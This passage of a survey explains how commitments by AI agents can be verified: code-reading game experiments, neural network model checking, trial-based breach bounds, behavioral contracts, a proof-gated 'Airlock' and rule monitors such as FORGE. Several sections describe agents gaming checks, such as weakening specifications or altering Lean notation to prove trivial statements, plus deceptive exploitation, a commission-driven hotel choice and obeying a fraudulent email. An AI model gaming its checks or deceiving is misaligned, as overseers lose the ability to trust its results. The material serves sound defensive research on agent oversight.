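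In the main experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for both players. Each program received its opponent's code as input and played a game of ten rounds. After each game, the model saw the opponent's program and the results and could rewrite its own code. This continued for ten games, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

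The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Based on a language model's classification of the programs, deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they did not do much better than those opponents. In a simulation of competing populations, agents that only maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game, while populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

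The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied on variants of tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. Cooperation over ten rounds can arise from the threat of retaliation alone, so the experiment is weak evidence that reading code produced it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not formally verify any of the programs.

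Glass used short plain-language documents as strategies instead of programs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided whether the first player would split 60 units equally with the other or take everything. The main tournament had nine strategies, and each played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

"Mirror", which shares if and only if the other would share with it, came first. Eight of the nine strategies shared with Mirror, while only five shared with the strategy that always shares and only one with the strategy that always takes. A strategy gained about five times as much from being shared with as it lost by sharing, so strategies that others shared with did well. Conditional cooperators dominated across a wide range of payoffs.

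When Mirror met itself, mutual sharing and mutual taking were both consistent with its rule, and the language model chose sharing. DupocBot reaches the same result by proof, but Mirror's result depended on one language model's judgement. That language model also carried out every strategy it interpreted, so no player could write one strategy and follow another. A buyer that reads a real seller's description of its policy has no assurance that the seller will follow it.

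## When an agent is a neural network or a language model

Even if a buyer obtained the real program of a seller built on a language model, it could not read the seller's policy in it. The program is a neural network, a function that computes its output using up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It contains no readable rule such as "deliver once the notice has arrived". Its input is open-ended text, so there are far too many possible messages to list. The same input can lead to different outputs, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The owner can also quickly replace the network or reword its instructions.

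The model checkers described so far need a finite list of local states and the actions allowed in each. Engineers can instead analyse the network's arithmetic, estimate a simpler model from the agent's behaviour, or have the language model write a small policy that runs in its place.

### Turning a network into constraints

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies systems much like interpreted systems, except that the states are lists of real numbers. Each agent observes part of the environment and feeds the observation and its memory into a network, which computes an action and an updated memory. The environment then moves to any state that its transition rule allows. Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio had earlier checked time-limited properties of groups of agents whose networks had no memory.

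To check such a system, an engineer translates each layer of the network into constraints that a solver can handle. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then usually applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sums are already linear. ReLU is not, but a yes-or-no variable d, equal to 0 or 1, solves this. If x is the sum and M is a number that x can never exceed in size, then y = ReLU(x) exactly when some d satisfies

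y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Md, y ≤ x + M(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces y = x, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. The solver looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints but violate the property. If there are none, the property holds for every permitted input, including those nobody tested. Each unit needs its own d at each time step, so a network with 64 units needs up to 640 of these variables for ten steps, and the solver may have to search through exponentially many combinations.

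A method that needs less computation tracks only the range of values that each number can take. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, a network has two inputs, a and b, between 0 and 1. It computes u = ReLU(b − a) and v = ReLU(a + b), adds u − v to its memory, and applies ReLU to the result. The memory starts at 0, and the property to verify is that it is at most 2 after three steps. Since u is at most 1 and v is at least 0, the memory can grow by at most 1 per step, so the ranges show only that it is at most 3 after three steps. But u and v depend on the same inputs, and v is never smaller than u, so the memory stays at 0. The exact constraints include this relationship, so they can prove that the memory is at most 2. Hosseini and colleagues combine the two methods by using the ranges to remove unnecessary yes-or-no variables. In this example, v doesn't need one because a + b is never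 negative.

This approach can decide any property with a time limit. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable in general, though some cases can still be solved. To prove that a property is always true, the checker looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If the property is true in every state in the set, it is always true. To disprove that something eventually happens, the checker looks for a loop in which it never happens, such as one where payment notices are lost endlessly.

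### The sizes that checkers can handle

Hosseini and colleagues proved in about ten seconds that a controller with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, two of the four tests exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds. The proof applies to an approximation made of linear pieces, which the checker used because the physics is not linear.

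They also compared their method with those of Akintunde and colleagues (2019) and Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023). The task was to verify whether a simulated lunar lander, controlled by a neural network with two layers of 32 units, stays within a given angle after a number of steps. The table gives the range of times in seconds for three angles.

| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
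| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over the limit | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | over the limit | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

With two or four agents, each controlled by a neural network with two layers of eight units, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The longest time limit tested was nine steps, which might be enough for one sale with a short deadline but not for a long trading relationship.

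*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers much larger networks. Thirteen tools competed on networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest classifies images, and a typical question is whether small changes to an image can change its classification. That question concerns a single pass through the network, whereas an agent's actions affect its later inputs. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

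The competition's sentence classifier had only about 4,000 parameters and took 30 numbers as input. Language models are far larger, and the inputs to check are also harder to specify. An engineer can define a small change to an image by limiting how much each pixel changes, but there is no comparable formula for "every message that a buyer who has paid might send". Even with a much faster solver, someone would have to specify which messages to check.

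Rounding also limits what a proof establishes, because many verification methods assume exact real numbers while computers round them. A counterexample very close to the threshold may therefore violate the property on one computer but not on another. The 2026 competition tightened its rules by running every counterexample in a fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

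### Learning a model from behaviour

A checker can ignore the network's arithmetic if the agent has few possible inputs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that queries the language model for its action in each relevant state, builds a model from these actions, and passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. In the buyer and seller example, the seller has only three reachable local states, so three prompts would be enough if the language model always gave the same response to the same prompt. Querying every possible prompt is no longer feasible if the prompt includes the buyer's messages.

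*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two alternatives. An engineer can define the model in advance and let the language model choose freely among the allowed actions, which leads to guarantees that hold for any agent. Or the engineer can build the model from records of what the agent did. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do the latter as follows:

1. Choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and describe each recorded situation by these facts alone.
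2. Count how often the agent moves from each combination of facts to each other one.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities, which gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
4. Use a model checker to compute the probability that the agent stays safe.

Suppose an engineer records 200 steps at which the seller had received a payment notice but not yet delivered. The seller delivered at 190 of them, waited at 8, and closed the order without delivering at 2. Waiting only postpones the outcome, so the estimated probability that a paid order arrives is 190/(190 + 2), or 99.0%. Wang and Wei add one to each count so that a possible step that was never observed does not get a probability of zero. This lowers the estimate to 191/(191 + 3), or 98.5%.

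The model checker calculates exactly, but any errors in the counts carry over into the result. Another 200 steps might include five closed orders instead of two, lowering the first estimate to about 97%. Small errors can also grow over a long run. If the seller breaks its commitment in 0.1% of sales, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 independent sales is 63%. If the true rate is 0.2%, the chance is 86%.

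Wang and Wei calculated how many recorded runs would be needed to estimate such probabilities to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. For a household robot controlled by a language model, their strongest guarantee would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task. They used 30 because they wanted to test whether the model gave useful warnings, not to certify it. Its warnings to the robot reduced the share of unsafe runs from 41% to 14%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 59% to 48%.

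More runs cannot correct a model that leaves out something important. Suppose a seller delivers ten orders to gain trust and keeps the money for the eleventh. If the recorded facts do not include the number of past orders, the seller will appear to have a one-in-eleven chance of breaching on every order. An engineer would think of recording that number only after suspecting such a seller.

### A thousand trials without a breach

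An engineer can also skip the Markov chain and simply count breaches. Suppose a seller keeps its commitment in all of 1,000 independent trials. If its true breach rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The bound is therefore about 0.3%. A seller with a higher breach rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. A seller with 1,000 orders a day could still average up to about three breaches a day within this bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a breach. If the engineer observes one breach in 1,000 trials, the bound rises to about 0.47%.

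The bound applies only to situations like those sampled, so repeating one order 1,000 times gives information only about that order. If 1% of real orders are of a kind that the trials left out, the seller might fail all of them, which raises the bound on its overall breach rate to about 1.3%. The bound also doesn't apply when a buyer searches for a message that makes the seller release the data without payment, because that message isn't randomly sampled.

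A judge also has to recognise the breaches. If the judge misses half of them, 1,000 trials without a reported breach only bound the breach rate at about 0.6%.

### Contracts for language-model agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a format for stating what a language-model agent must do. A contract lists preconditions, hard constraints that the agent must never violate, soft constraints that it may violate briefly, and ways to recover from such violations. These contracts restrict one agent's behaviour and do not need a creditor.

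An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if two things are true over a session of a given length:

- With probability at least p, it satisfies every hard constraint at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers within k steps.

The seller's commitment fits this format if the only soft constraint is "no buyer is waiting for data it has paid for", with δ = 0. Payment violates the constraint and delivery restores it. The condition is then that, with probability at least p, the seller delivers within k steps of every payment. Bhardwaj expresses both conditions in a probabilistic temporal logic, so a model checker could test them if the engineer had a suitable finite model of the agent.

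Repairing violations can make an agent much more reliable over many steps. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it completes 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If it can repair 95% of violations in time, it completes them with no violation left unrepaired at least 95% of the time. But repair does not help with actions nobody can undo, such as sending confidential data to the wrong buyer.

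Bhardwaj tested seven language models in 1,980 sessions. With the contract in its instructions, each model satisfied between 88% and 100% of the hard constraints. A single hard violation breaches the contract, so any model that scored below 100% breached it in some sessions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged compliance. The experiments therefore measured how the agents behaved in particular sessions, according to a judge that can make mistakes, and did not verify the agents.

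Open-ended tasks also require contracts that allow more than one good outcome. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes contracts that specify a class of acceptable outcomes, including refusing for a good reason or handing the case to someone else. Under such a contract, a seller that suspects that a payment notice is forged could ask a person to check it without breaching the contract.

Engineers often estimate the reliability of a group of agents by multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent passed to another. When both agents used the same language model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different language model for the second agent reduced this overlap.

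Suppose a marketplace has a seller and a backup seller that each fail 5% of the time. If they failed independently, both would fail in 0.25% of orders. With a 90% overlap, both fail in about 4.7%, so the backup is almost useless. When both agents have to succeed, the same overlap raises the success rate from 90.3% to 94.7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to calculate a guaranteed minimum reliability from measurements of how often agents succeed together, without assuming independence.

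### Running a checked policy instead

Before deployment, the language model can also write a policy simple enough to check, such as the honest seller's two rules (deliver once the notice has arrived, otherwise wait). Once a model checker has verified the policy, the seller runs it instead of the language model.

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the parameters of a very small neural network directly from a description of the task. The model checker Storm computes the probability that the resulting policy meets the requirement, and the language model can revise the policy if the probability is too low. In 18 runs with two language models and three environments, the first version always achieved the highest possible probability. In a further test with a more complex safety requirement, training on examples of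 good actions raised one policy's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement, which can happen when a policy is wrong in a single critical state. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the violation.

The language model must not be able to pass the check by weakening the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write programs and prove them correct, uses a script to detect such changes. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025) describes a system for robots in which a language model turns an instruction into both the specification and the code. Passing the check then shows that the code matches the specification, but the language model may have mistranslated the user's intentions.

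The main drawback is inflexibility. The two-rule seller cannot respond to a buyer that pays twice, asks for another file format or wants the data sent to a colleague. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with steel-rolling controllers that a language model wrote in Python. The best single controller stalled under unfamiliar operating conditions. Choosing from a small set of controllers for each job worked better, but an engineer would then have to check every controller in the set.

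The owner can regain some flexibility by letting the language model bargain with the buyer and then write a policy for the agreed contract. After the two sides sign, unexpected requests go to a person. Letting the language model interpret messages for the policy while the policy runs is riskier. If the model mistakes "I will pay tomorrow" for a payment notice, even a verified policy will send the data to a buyer who hasn't paid. The policy should confirm payment from the bank's records instead.

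### What each check covers

| Method | What a successful check establishes | What would invalidate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify the network | These exact parameters satisfy the property for every permitted input, in the given model of the environment | New parameters, inputs outside the permitted range, different rounding, or an inaccurate model of the environment |
| Estimate from behaviour | With a stated confidence, the breach rate is below a bound in situations like those sampled | A new version of the agent, different buyers, trials that were not independent, missed breaches or, for a Markov chain, missing facts |
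| Run a checked policy | The written policy satisfies the property on every path of the model | A change to the policy, misread inputs, actions taken outside the policy, or events missing from the model |

Any change to the agent means repeating the check. Rechecking the two-rule seller takes a fraction of a second, while a new version of a language model needs another 1,000 trials just to restore the 0.3% bound. For the data sale, it therefore makes sense to leave delivery to a checked policy and use trials for the bargaining, where mistakes are easier to correct before anyone signs. Neither method protects a buyer from a seller that can deviate undetectably by submitting one agent for checking and running another.

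## Requiring a proof before each action

A buyer does not need to trust the seller's agent if another program controls everything that agent does. The two owners verify the contract and the controlling program in advance. The agent must prove that each action complies with the contract before the program carries it out. The agent can be a language model that nobody has checked, and its owner can replace it during the sale.

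### Proof-carrying code

This approach adapts a method for safely running programs written by strangers, which Necula described in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It works as follows:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The author of a program writes a formal proof that the program follows the policy.
3. The computer receives both, works out from the program what the proof has to establish, and checks the proof.
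4. If the proof is valid, the computer can run the program as often as it likes without checking it again.

The computer's owner does not need to trust the program's author. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The author also has to do the harder work of finding the proof, which can take a long search or human help. A small program can then check it.

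Necula tried this on packet filters, which run inside the operating system and select the network traffic that an application receives. Hand-written filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a restricted language, where the operating system had to check memory accesses while the filter ran.

Nobody can supply such a proof for a whole language model. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require a proof for each tool call, meaning each request by the agent to do something outside its own program. The proof covers only the call's effects, so it doesn't matter how the agent chose the call.

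### The contract and its tools

In this design, the agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money, documents and passwords that the contract covers. The agent can affect the outside world only by sending the Airlock a request to use a tool, with a proof attached. The Airlock's source code is public. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to confirm that the machine is running this code. In remote attestation, the machine's hardware certifies which software is running.

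The parties agree on:

- the facts that make up the state, such as how much money the agent has committed;
- the clauses, which must be true at every moment while the contract is in force;
- the view, which is the part of the state that the agent can see;
- the tools, each with a model of the states the system might pass through while the tool runs;
- the goal, which entitles the agent's owner to payment;
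- the conditions that end the contract without payment, such as a deadline.

A tool's model must include every event that can happen, not only what the tool is supposed to do. For example, a booking may succeed, fail or never return an answer, and prices may change in the meantime. The model can also include events that never happen.

Some conditions, such as whether a hotel suits a family, have no formula. The parties can appoint an "expert" to judge these, for example a particular language model with a fixed prompt. The Airlock records the expert's verdict, and the contract treats it as true.

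### What the agent has to prove

Let C(s) mean that all the clauses are true in state s, and let View(s) be what the agent sees in that state. D(i, s, s′) means that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i that starts in s may pass through s′. If the agent sees v, it must prove this statement, called the obligation:

∀s [(View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → (∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)))]

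Here s ranges over the states in which the contract is in force. For any such state that fits what the agent sees and satisfies the clauses, the tool's model must cover a call from that state, and the clauses must be true in every state the call might pass through.

The condition ∃s′ D(i, s, s′) excludes calls that the model doesn't cover. Without it, such a call would pass automatically, just as a weak commitment is true when its antecedent can never occur.

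Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the obligation also fits the definition of knowledge in epistemic logic, because the agent has to know that the call is safe. Hiding information from the agent can therefore make useful calls impossible to prove safe. Suppose the budget is 2,000 EUR and the view hides how much the agent has already committed. The agent cannot rule out that it has committed the whole budget, so it cannot prove that any further purchase is safe.

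The Airlock writes out the obligation because an agent that could choose the statement could prove something trivial instead. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a system for checking Lean proofs in which agents did this by changing the notation, so that a harmless-looking statement meant something else.

### The travel contract

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa within 30 days. Three clauses must hold throughout:

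- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.

The family also puts 300 EUR into escrow with the Airlock as payment for the agency. This money is separate from the travel budget.

Suppose the agent has booked nothing yet. The expert has given Hotel Aurora an 8 and has not rated Hotel Belvedere. The agent considers booking the first night at the Aurora for 900 EUR or at the Belvedere for 260 EUR. During either call, the Airlock's records may or may not include the new booking, so the agent has to check both cases.

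| Proposed call | Possible state during the call | Committed | Ratings of booked hotels | Passport | Clauses true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora, 900 EUR | not yet recorded | 0 EUR | no bookings | not sent | yes |
| Aurora, 900 EUR | recorded | 900 EUR | 8 | not sent | yes |
| Belvedere, 260 EUR | not yet recorded | 0 EUR | no bookings | not sent | yes |
| Belvedere, 260 EUR | recorded | 260 EUR | none | not sent | no |

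The obligation for the Aurora is true, and Lean's standard automation can prove it by going through the cases. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking. The obligation for the Belvedere is false, so the agent cannot supply a valid proof and the Airlock refuses the call.

In Ciliberto and colleagues' example session, the agent favors the Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. After the refusal, it asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same rating because the Airlock reuses the recorded verdict. Later, the agent receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The agent tries, and the Airlock refuses because the recipient is not the consulate. The Airlock can refuse these actions even though it has no way of detecting the conflict of interest or the fraud.

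Money counts against the budget once the agent commits it, even if the hotel has not charged it yet. If the Airlock counted only charges, the agent could commit 2,700 EUR by booking three nights at 900 EUR each before the first charge arrived. The payment tool therefore records the maximum charge before it sends the payment instruction.

### Between calls

The world keeps changing while the agent thinks, so the Airlock runs its own control step between calls. This step can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. It also starts the contract, but only if all the clauses are true at that moment.

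Suppose an agent may spend 100 EUR on computing jobs that together cost up to 2 EUR a minute and take up to five minutes to stop. The contract has to reserve 10 EUR for stopping them. If the control step runs once a minute, it can leave the jobs running only while the bill is at most 88 EUR. At 88 EUR, another minute could bring the bill to 90 EUR, and stopping the jobs could then bring it to 100 EUR.

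Finding a proof takes time as well, so the state may have changed by the time the Airlock receives the proof. The agent chooses a number n and proves that the call is safe after any number of control steps up to n. If the proof arrives after more than n steps, the Airlock does not use it. Suppose a metered service can add 1 EUR to the bill at each control step and the agent has 100 EUR left. The agent can prove that a call costing at most 90 EUR in total is safe within 10 steps, but not within 11. A larger n gives the agent more time to find a proof but makes the statement harder to satisfy.

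### Getting paid

The agent can collect the escrow only after proving that it has reached the goal, which here means confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The Airlock then pays the agency 300 EUR without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold money the agency has earned. If the consulate refuses the visa or the 30 days run out, the control step ends the contract and refunds the family.

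The same arrangement could remove the seller's incentive to default in the sale of data, where the price is 10 and delivery costs the seller 6. The buyer puts 10 into escrow, and the seller can collect it by proving that the data have arrived. The seller therefore gains 4 by delivering and nothing otherwise. This works in a single sale, even if the buyer cannot read the seller's code. The seller also doesn't depend on a payment notice that may get lost, because the contract starts only once the Airlock holds the money.

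The Airlock still needs a way to check whether the right data arrived. It can count files, but an expert may have to judge their quality, and a seller could design bad data to win the expert's approval. Ciliberto and colleagues raise the same concern about hotel descriptions. They suggest testing the expert on misleading examples before signing and limiting repeated attempts.

### The main theorem

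Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once a contract has started, its clauses are true at every moment until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. This includes the moments while a tool is running. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Sound checking: the proof checker accepts a proof only if the statement is true.
- Coverage: the models include every state the system can actually reach while a permitted tool or the control step runs.
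- Control: the control step starts the contract only in a state where the clauses are true, and keeps them true whenever it runs.
- Execution: the Airlock runs as specified. In particular, it runs one operation at a time, reads the state after each one, and runs exactly the call that the proof was about, within the agreed number of steps.

The proof follows the operations in order. The clauses are true at the start because of the control assumption, which also covers every later control step. When the agent makes a call, the Airlock has already accepted a proof of the obligation, so the obligation is true by sound checking. The obligation covers the state in which the call begins, so the clauses are true in every state that the model allows during the call. By coverage, these include every state that actually occurs. The next operation therefore starts from a state in which the clauses are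 true.

None of the four assumptions is about the agent's motives. A malicious agent can choose which calls to request and what to submit as proof, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

The coverage assumption would depend on the agent, however, if the agent could act without going through the Airlock. Suppose the travel agent also had the password to the family's bank account. It could empty the account while an approved booking was running. A model that left this out would be wrong, and one that included it would make every booking impossible to prove safe. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add an isolation assumption for the guarantee to extend to every agent. The agent runs in a sandbox without network access, except perhaps to the company that runs its language model, and the Airlock keeps the passwords. (That company then sees whatever the agent sees, so the contract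 has to treat it as a recipient of the information.)

With isolation in place, the parties can justify the other assumptions once and reuse the result for any agent. An engineer who relies on trials has to repeat them for every new version of a language model. The parties still have to trust the Airlock, the hardware it runs on and the tool models, but these change less often than language models.

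### Deciding by rules

A simpler system can decide for itself whether to allow each action, so that the agent doesn't have to prove anything. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, place a monitor between an agent and the outside world. It lets an action through only if:

- the target is within the agreed scope;
- the contract allows this kind of action;
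- the contract does not explicitly forbid it;
- the running totals stay within their budgets;
- any information that the action is declared to disclose goes to a permitted recipient.

David and colleagues prove that the actions the monitor lets through satisfy the contract, again without any assumption about the agent's behaviour. The monitor must intercept every relevant action and describe it correctly. It cannot detect secrets hidden in a permitted message or in the timing of messages.

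They also show why it helps to check an action only when the agent attempts it. If an agent can acquire arbitrary new tools, no algorithm can decide in advance whether a tool will ever attempt something forbidden, for the same reason that no buyer can predict what every seller's program will do. But deciding whether to allow a particular attempt is easy. If running totals are stored, the time needed grows only with the number of budgets and declared disclosures.

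Some rules depend on where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that records which messages, files and results may have influenced each action. The user writes rules in Datalog, a database language in which every query on a finite set of facts has a definite answer. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, even through a long chain of intermediate steps. FORGE can guarantee that the rules are followed only if it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts.

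Palumbo and colleagues measured how such rules affect security and task completion. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attacks hidden in the material an agent reads, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% of attacked runs. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. On a customer-service benchmark, completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. FORGE returns a reason with each refusal, so the agent can correct a mistake and try again. The median decision on the customer-service benchmark took less than a millisecond.

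### When proofs are worth the trouble

Palumbo and colleagues leave it to whoever writes the rules to make sure that the rules protect what the parties care about, and FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the rules do. Rules can also be too strict. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a limit of 600 EUR a night, which keeps a three-night trip within 2,000 EUR. The limit forbids one night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500 EUR, although the total is only 1,900 EUR.

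The travel contract illustrates how proofs work, but it understates what rules can do and doesn't show that anyone needs proofs. A monitor could add each booking to the running total and compare the result with 2,000 EUR, and the contracts of David and colleagues include budgets of this kind. With a further rule about ratings, the monitor would permit exactly the hotel bookings that the agent can prove safe.

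Proofs have an advantage when it is easy to state what must never happen but hard to list the actions that could lead to it. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. "No crash" is a short clause, but a rule for when the car may accelerate would have to cover every dangerous situation. With proofs, the agent only has to deal with its current situation.

They also prove that their obligation is the most permissive safe test, given the tool models, the agent's current view and the time limit on the proof. Any other safe test permits only calls whose obligations are true. If no algorithm can decide which obligations are true, every safe test that a computer can evaluate must reject some safe calls. An agent might still be able to prove that some of those calls are safe.

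Other systems fall between rules and supplied proofs. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), which also builds on Necula's work, the agent describes its action in a fixed format, and a solver evaluates a formula that combines the current state, the action and the safety conditions. The agent doesn't have to write a proof, but the solver must be able to handle the conditions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for single actions. A certificate might prove that the user owns a file and that the file is more than 30 days old, but not that these are the right conditions to check.

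A lighter alternative is to keep signed records and check them afterwards. Gillin (2026), in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*, describes software that lets a buyer and a seller each keep a tamper-evident history and compare the two later. This can expose conflicting accounts but cannot stop a breach, and Action State's founder acknowledges that a preserved record may be inaccurate or incomplete.

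### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the harder case, in which several agents act on shared resources, to a second paper. For example, if a firm's 20 buyers draw on the same account, each buyer's tool models have to allow for whatever the other 19 might spend during a call. Unless something limits that spending, no buyer can prove that a purchase is safe.

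It is also unclear how often agents would find the proofs they need. Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements of the time or cost. Proofs about simple budgets and lists of permitted recipients should be easy to find, and language models can already write long proofs in Lean. But a clause can be any precise statement, so agents will be unable to prove some true obligations in time. The Airlock then refuses a safe call, and the agent has to try something else or give up. Ciliberto and colleagues say that an evaluation should count completed tasks as well as breaches, because a system that refuses every call never breaks a contract.

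More fundamentally, the theorem guarantees safety but does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task, since an agent that does nothing breaks none of the clauses. In the data sale, the Airlock cannot ensure AG(paid → AF delivered), because it cannot make an idle seller deliver. It can ensure that the seller receives the money only if the goal is true when payment begins. With a deadline, it can also ensure that either payment or the procedure for ending the contract begins in time, though a bank may still fail to complete the transfer. This is enough for a buyer that mainly fears losing its money, but not for one that must have the data by Friday.

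### Contracts that harm others

Enforceable commitments can also help people do harm. Suppose two sellers agree never to charge less than 15 for data that they could profitably sell for 10. Such agreements often collapse because each seller gains by secretly undercutting the other. If each seller runs its agent in an Airlock under a contract that sets this minimum price, neither agent can charge less than 15, and the buyers pay more.

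Threats can become more credible in the same way. A blackmailer who would gain nothing by publishing a secret might back down if the victim refuses to pay. But if a contract requires publication at a deadline unless the money has arrived, the blackmailer can no longer back down, and the victim has more reason to pay.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can sustain harmful coordination and strengthen threats. They suggest that certain contracts could require extra approval or disclosure before anyone can use an Airlock for them, and that Airlocks could restrict the available tools. They write that deciding which agreements to permit "requires a broader institutional account".

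This is a reasonable division of labour, but the proposed safeguards may be hard to enforce. Anyone can host an Airlock and the code is public, so two sellers who want to fix prices could run their own copy without asking for approval. Authorities would have more control over services that the sellers cannot replace, such as banks and marketplaces, which could refuse to deal with unsupervised Airlocks.

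## From a checked specification to the running system

An Airlock can enforce every clause of a contract and still leave the client with a useless trip if the clauses omit something the client wanted. Its guarantee also assumes that the tool models cover everything that can happen. Other kinds of verification have the same limits, because a proof relates one formal description to another and can't establish that either matches what a person wants or how an airline behaves.

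A commitment passes through five layers: the intention, the specification, the model, the code and the world. Suppose a travel agency's agent promises a customer, "If you pay, I will book you a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there." The table shows how each layer can fail to match the one above it.

| Layer | In this example | Possible mismatch with the layer above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | A three-night holiday in Lisbon | |
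| Specification | AG(paid → AF(flight booked ∧ hotel booked)) | The formula does not require the dates to match |
| Model | States for the payment, the flight and the hotel | The model leaves out that an airline can cancel a confirmed ticket |
| Code | The agent's booking program | After a timeout, the program repeats its request and buys two tickets |
| World | Airlines, hotels, banks and data providers | A data provider reports a cancellation that never happened, and the program refunds a customer who flew |

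A model checker only compares the specification with the model, so it can't detect when the model omits a step that real airlines take.

### From intention to specification

The agent satisfies the formula if it books a flight for 3 June and a hotel room from 20 June. No proof checker will flag the mismatched dates. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that states the wrong thing. They suggest reviewed templates for common transactions, such as payments and bookings, so that people don't have to start from scratch each time.

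Language models can draft a specification from a plain request, but the drafts are often wrong in ways that are hard to see. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several measurements of this. When one agent formalised graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, 89.5% of its versions compiled but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In another test, a language model had to formalise the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition can never be true and the false claim becomes provable. Weak commitments have the same defect when their condition can never be true.

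A better use of language models is to attack a draft. For the holiday, this could work as follows:

1. One language model drafts the formula, and another lists trips that no customer would want, such as one where the hotel is in a different city.
2. For each item on the list, a solver looks for a trip that satisfies the formula and also fits the unwanted description.
3. If it finds one, the customer confirms that the trip is unacceptable and the engineer adds a clause.
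4. The engineer also tries out trips that the customer would accept, to catch clauses that are too strict.

The repaired clause should require a hotel room for every night between landing and the flight home. A more obvious repair is to require that the hotel booking starts on the day the flight lands, but this would rule out a booking from 3 June for a customer who lands at half past midnight on 4 June and needs a room that night.

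This search covers only the unwanted trips that somebody thought to list. Random examples can help find the rest. If the flight and the hotel booking can each start on any of 30 days, 900 combinations satisfy the original formula, but only 30 have matching dates. A customer who looks at one random trip has a 97% chance of seeing the problem. Rare mistakes are much harder to find this way. Some requirements are also hard to express as formulas at all. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that a program must display prominently.

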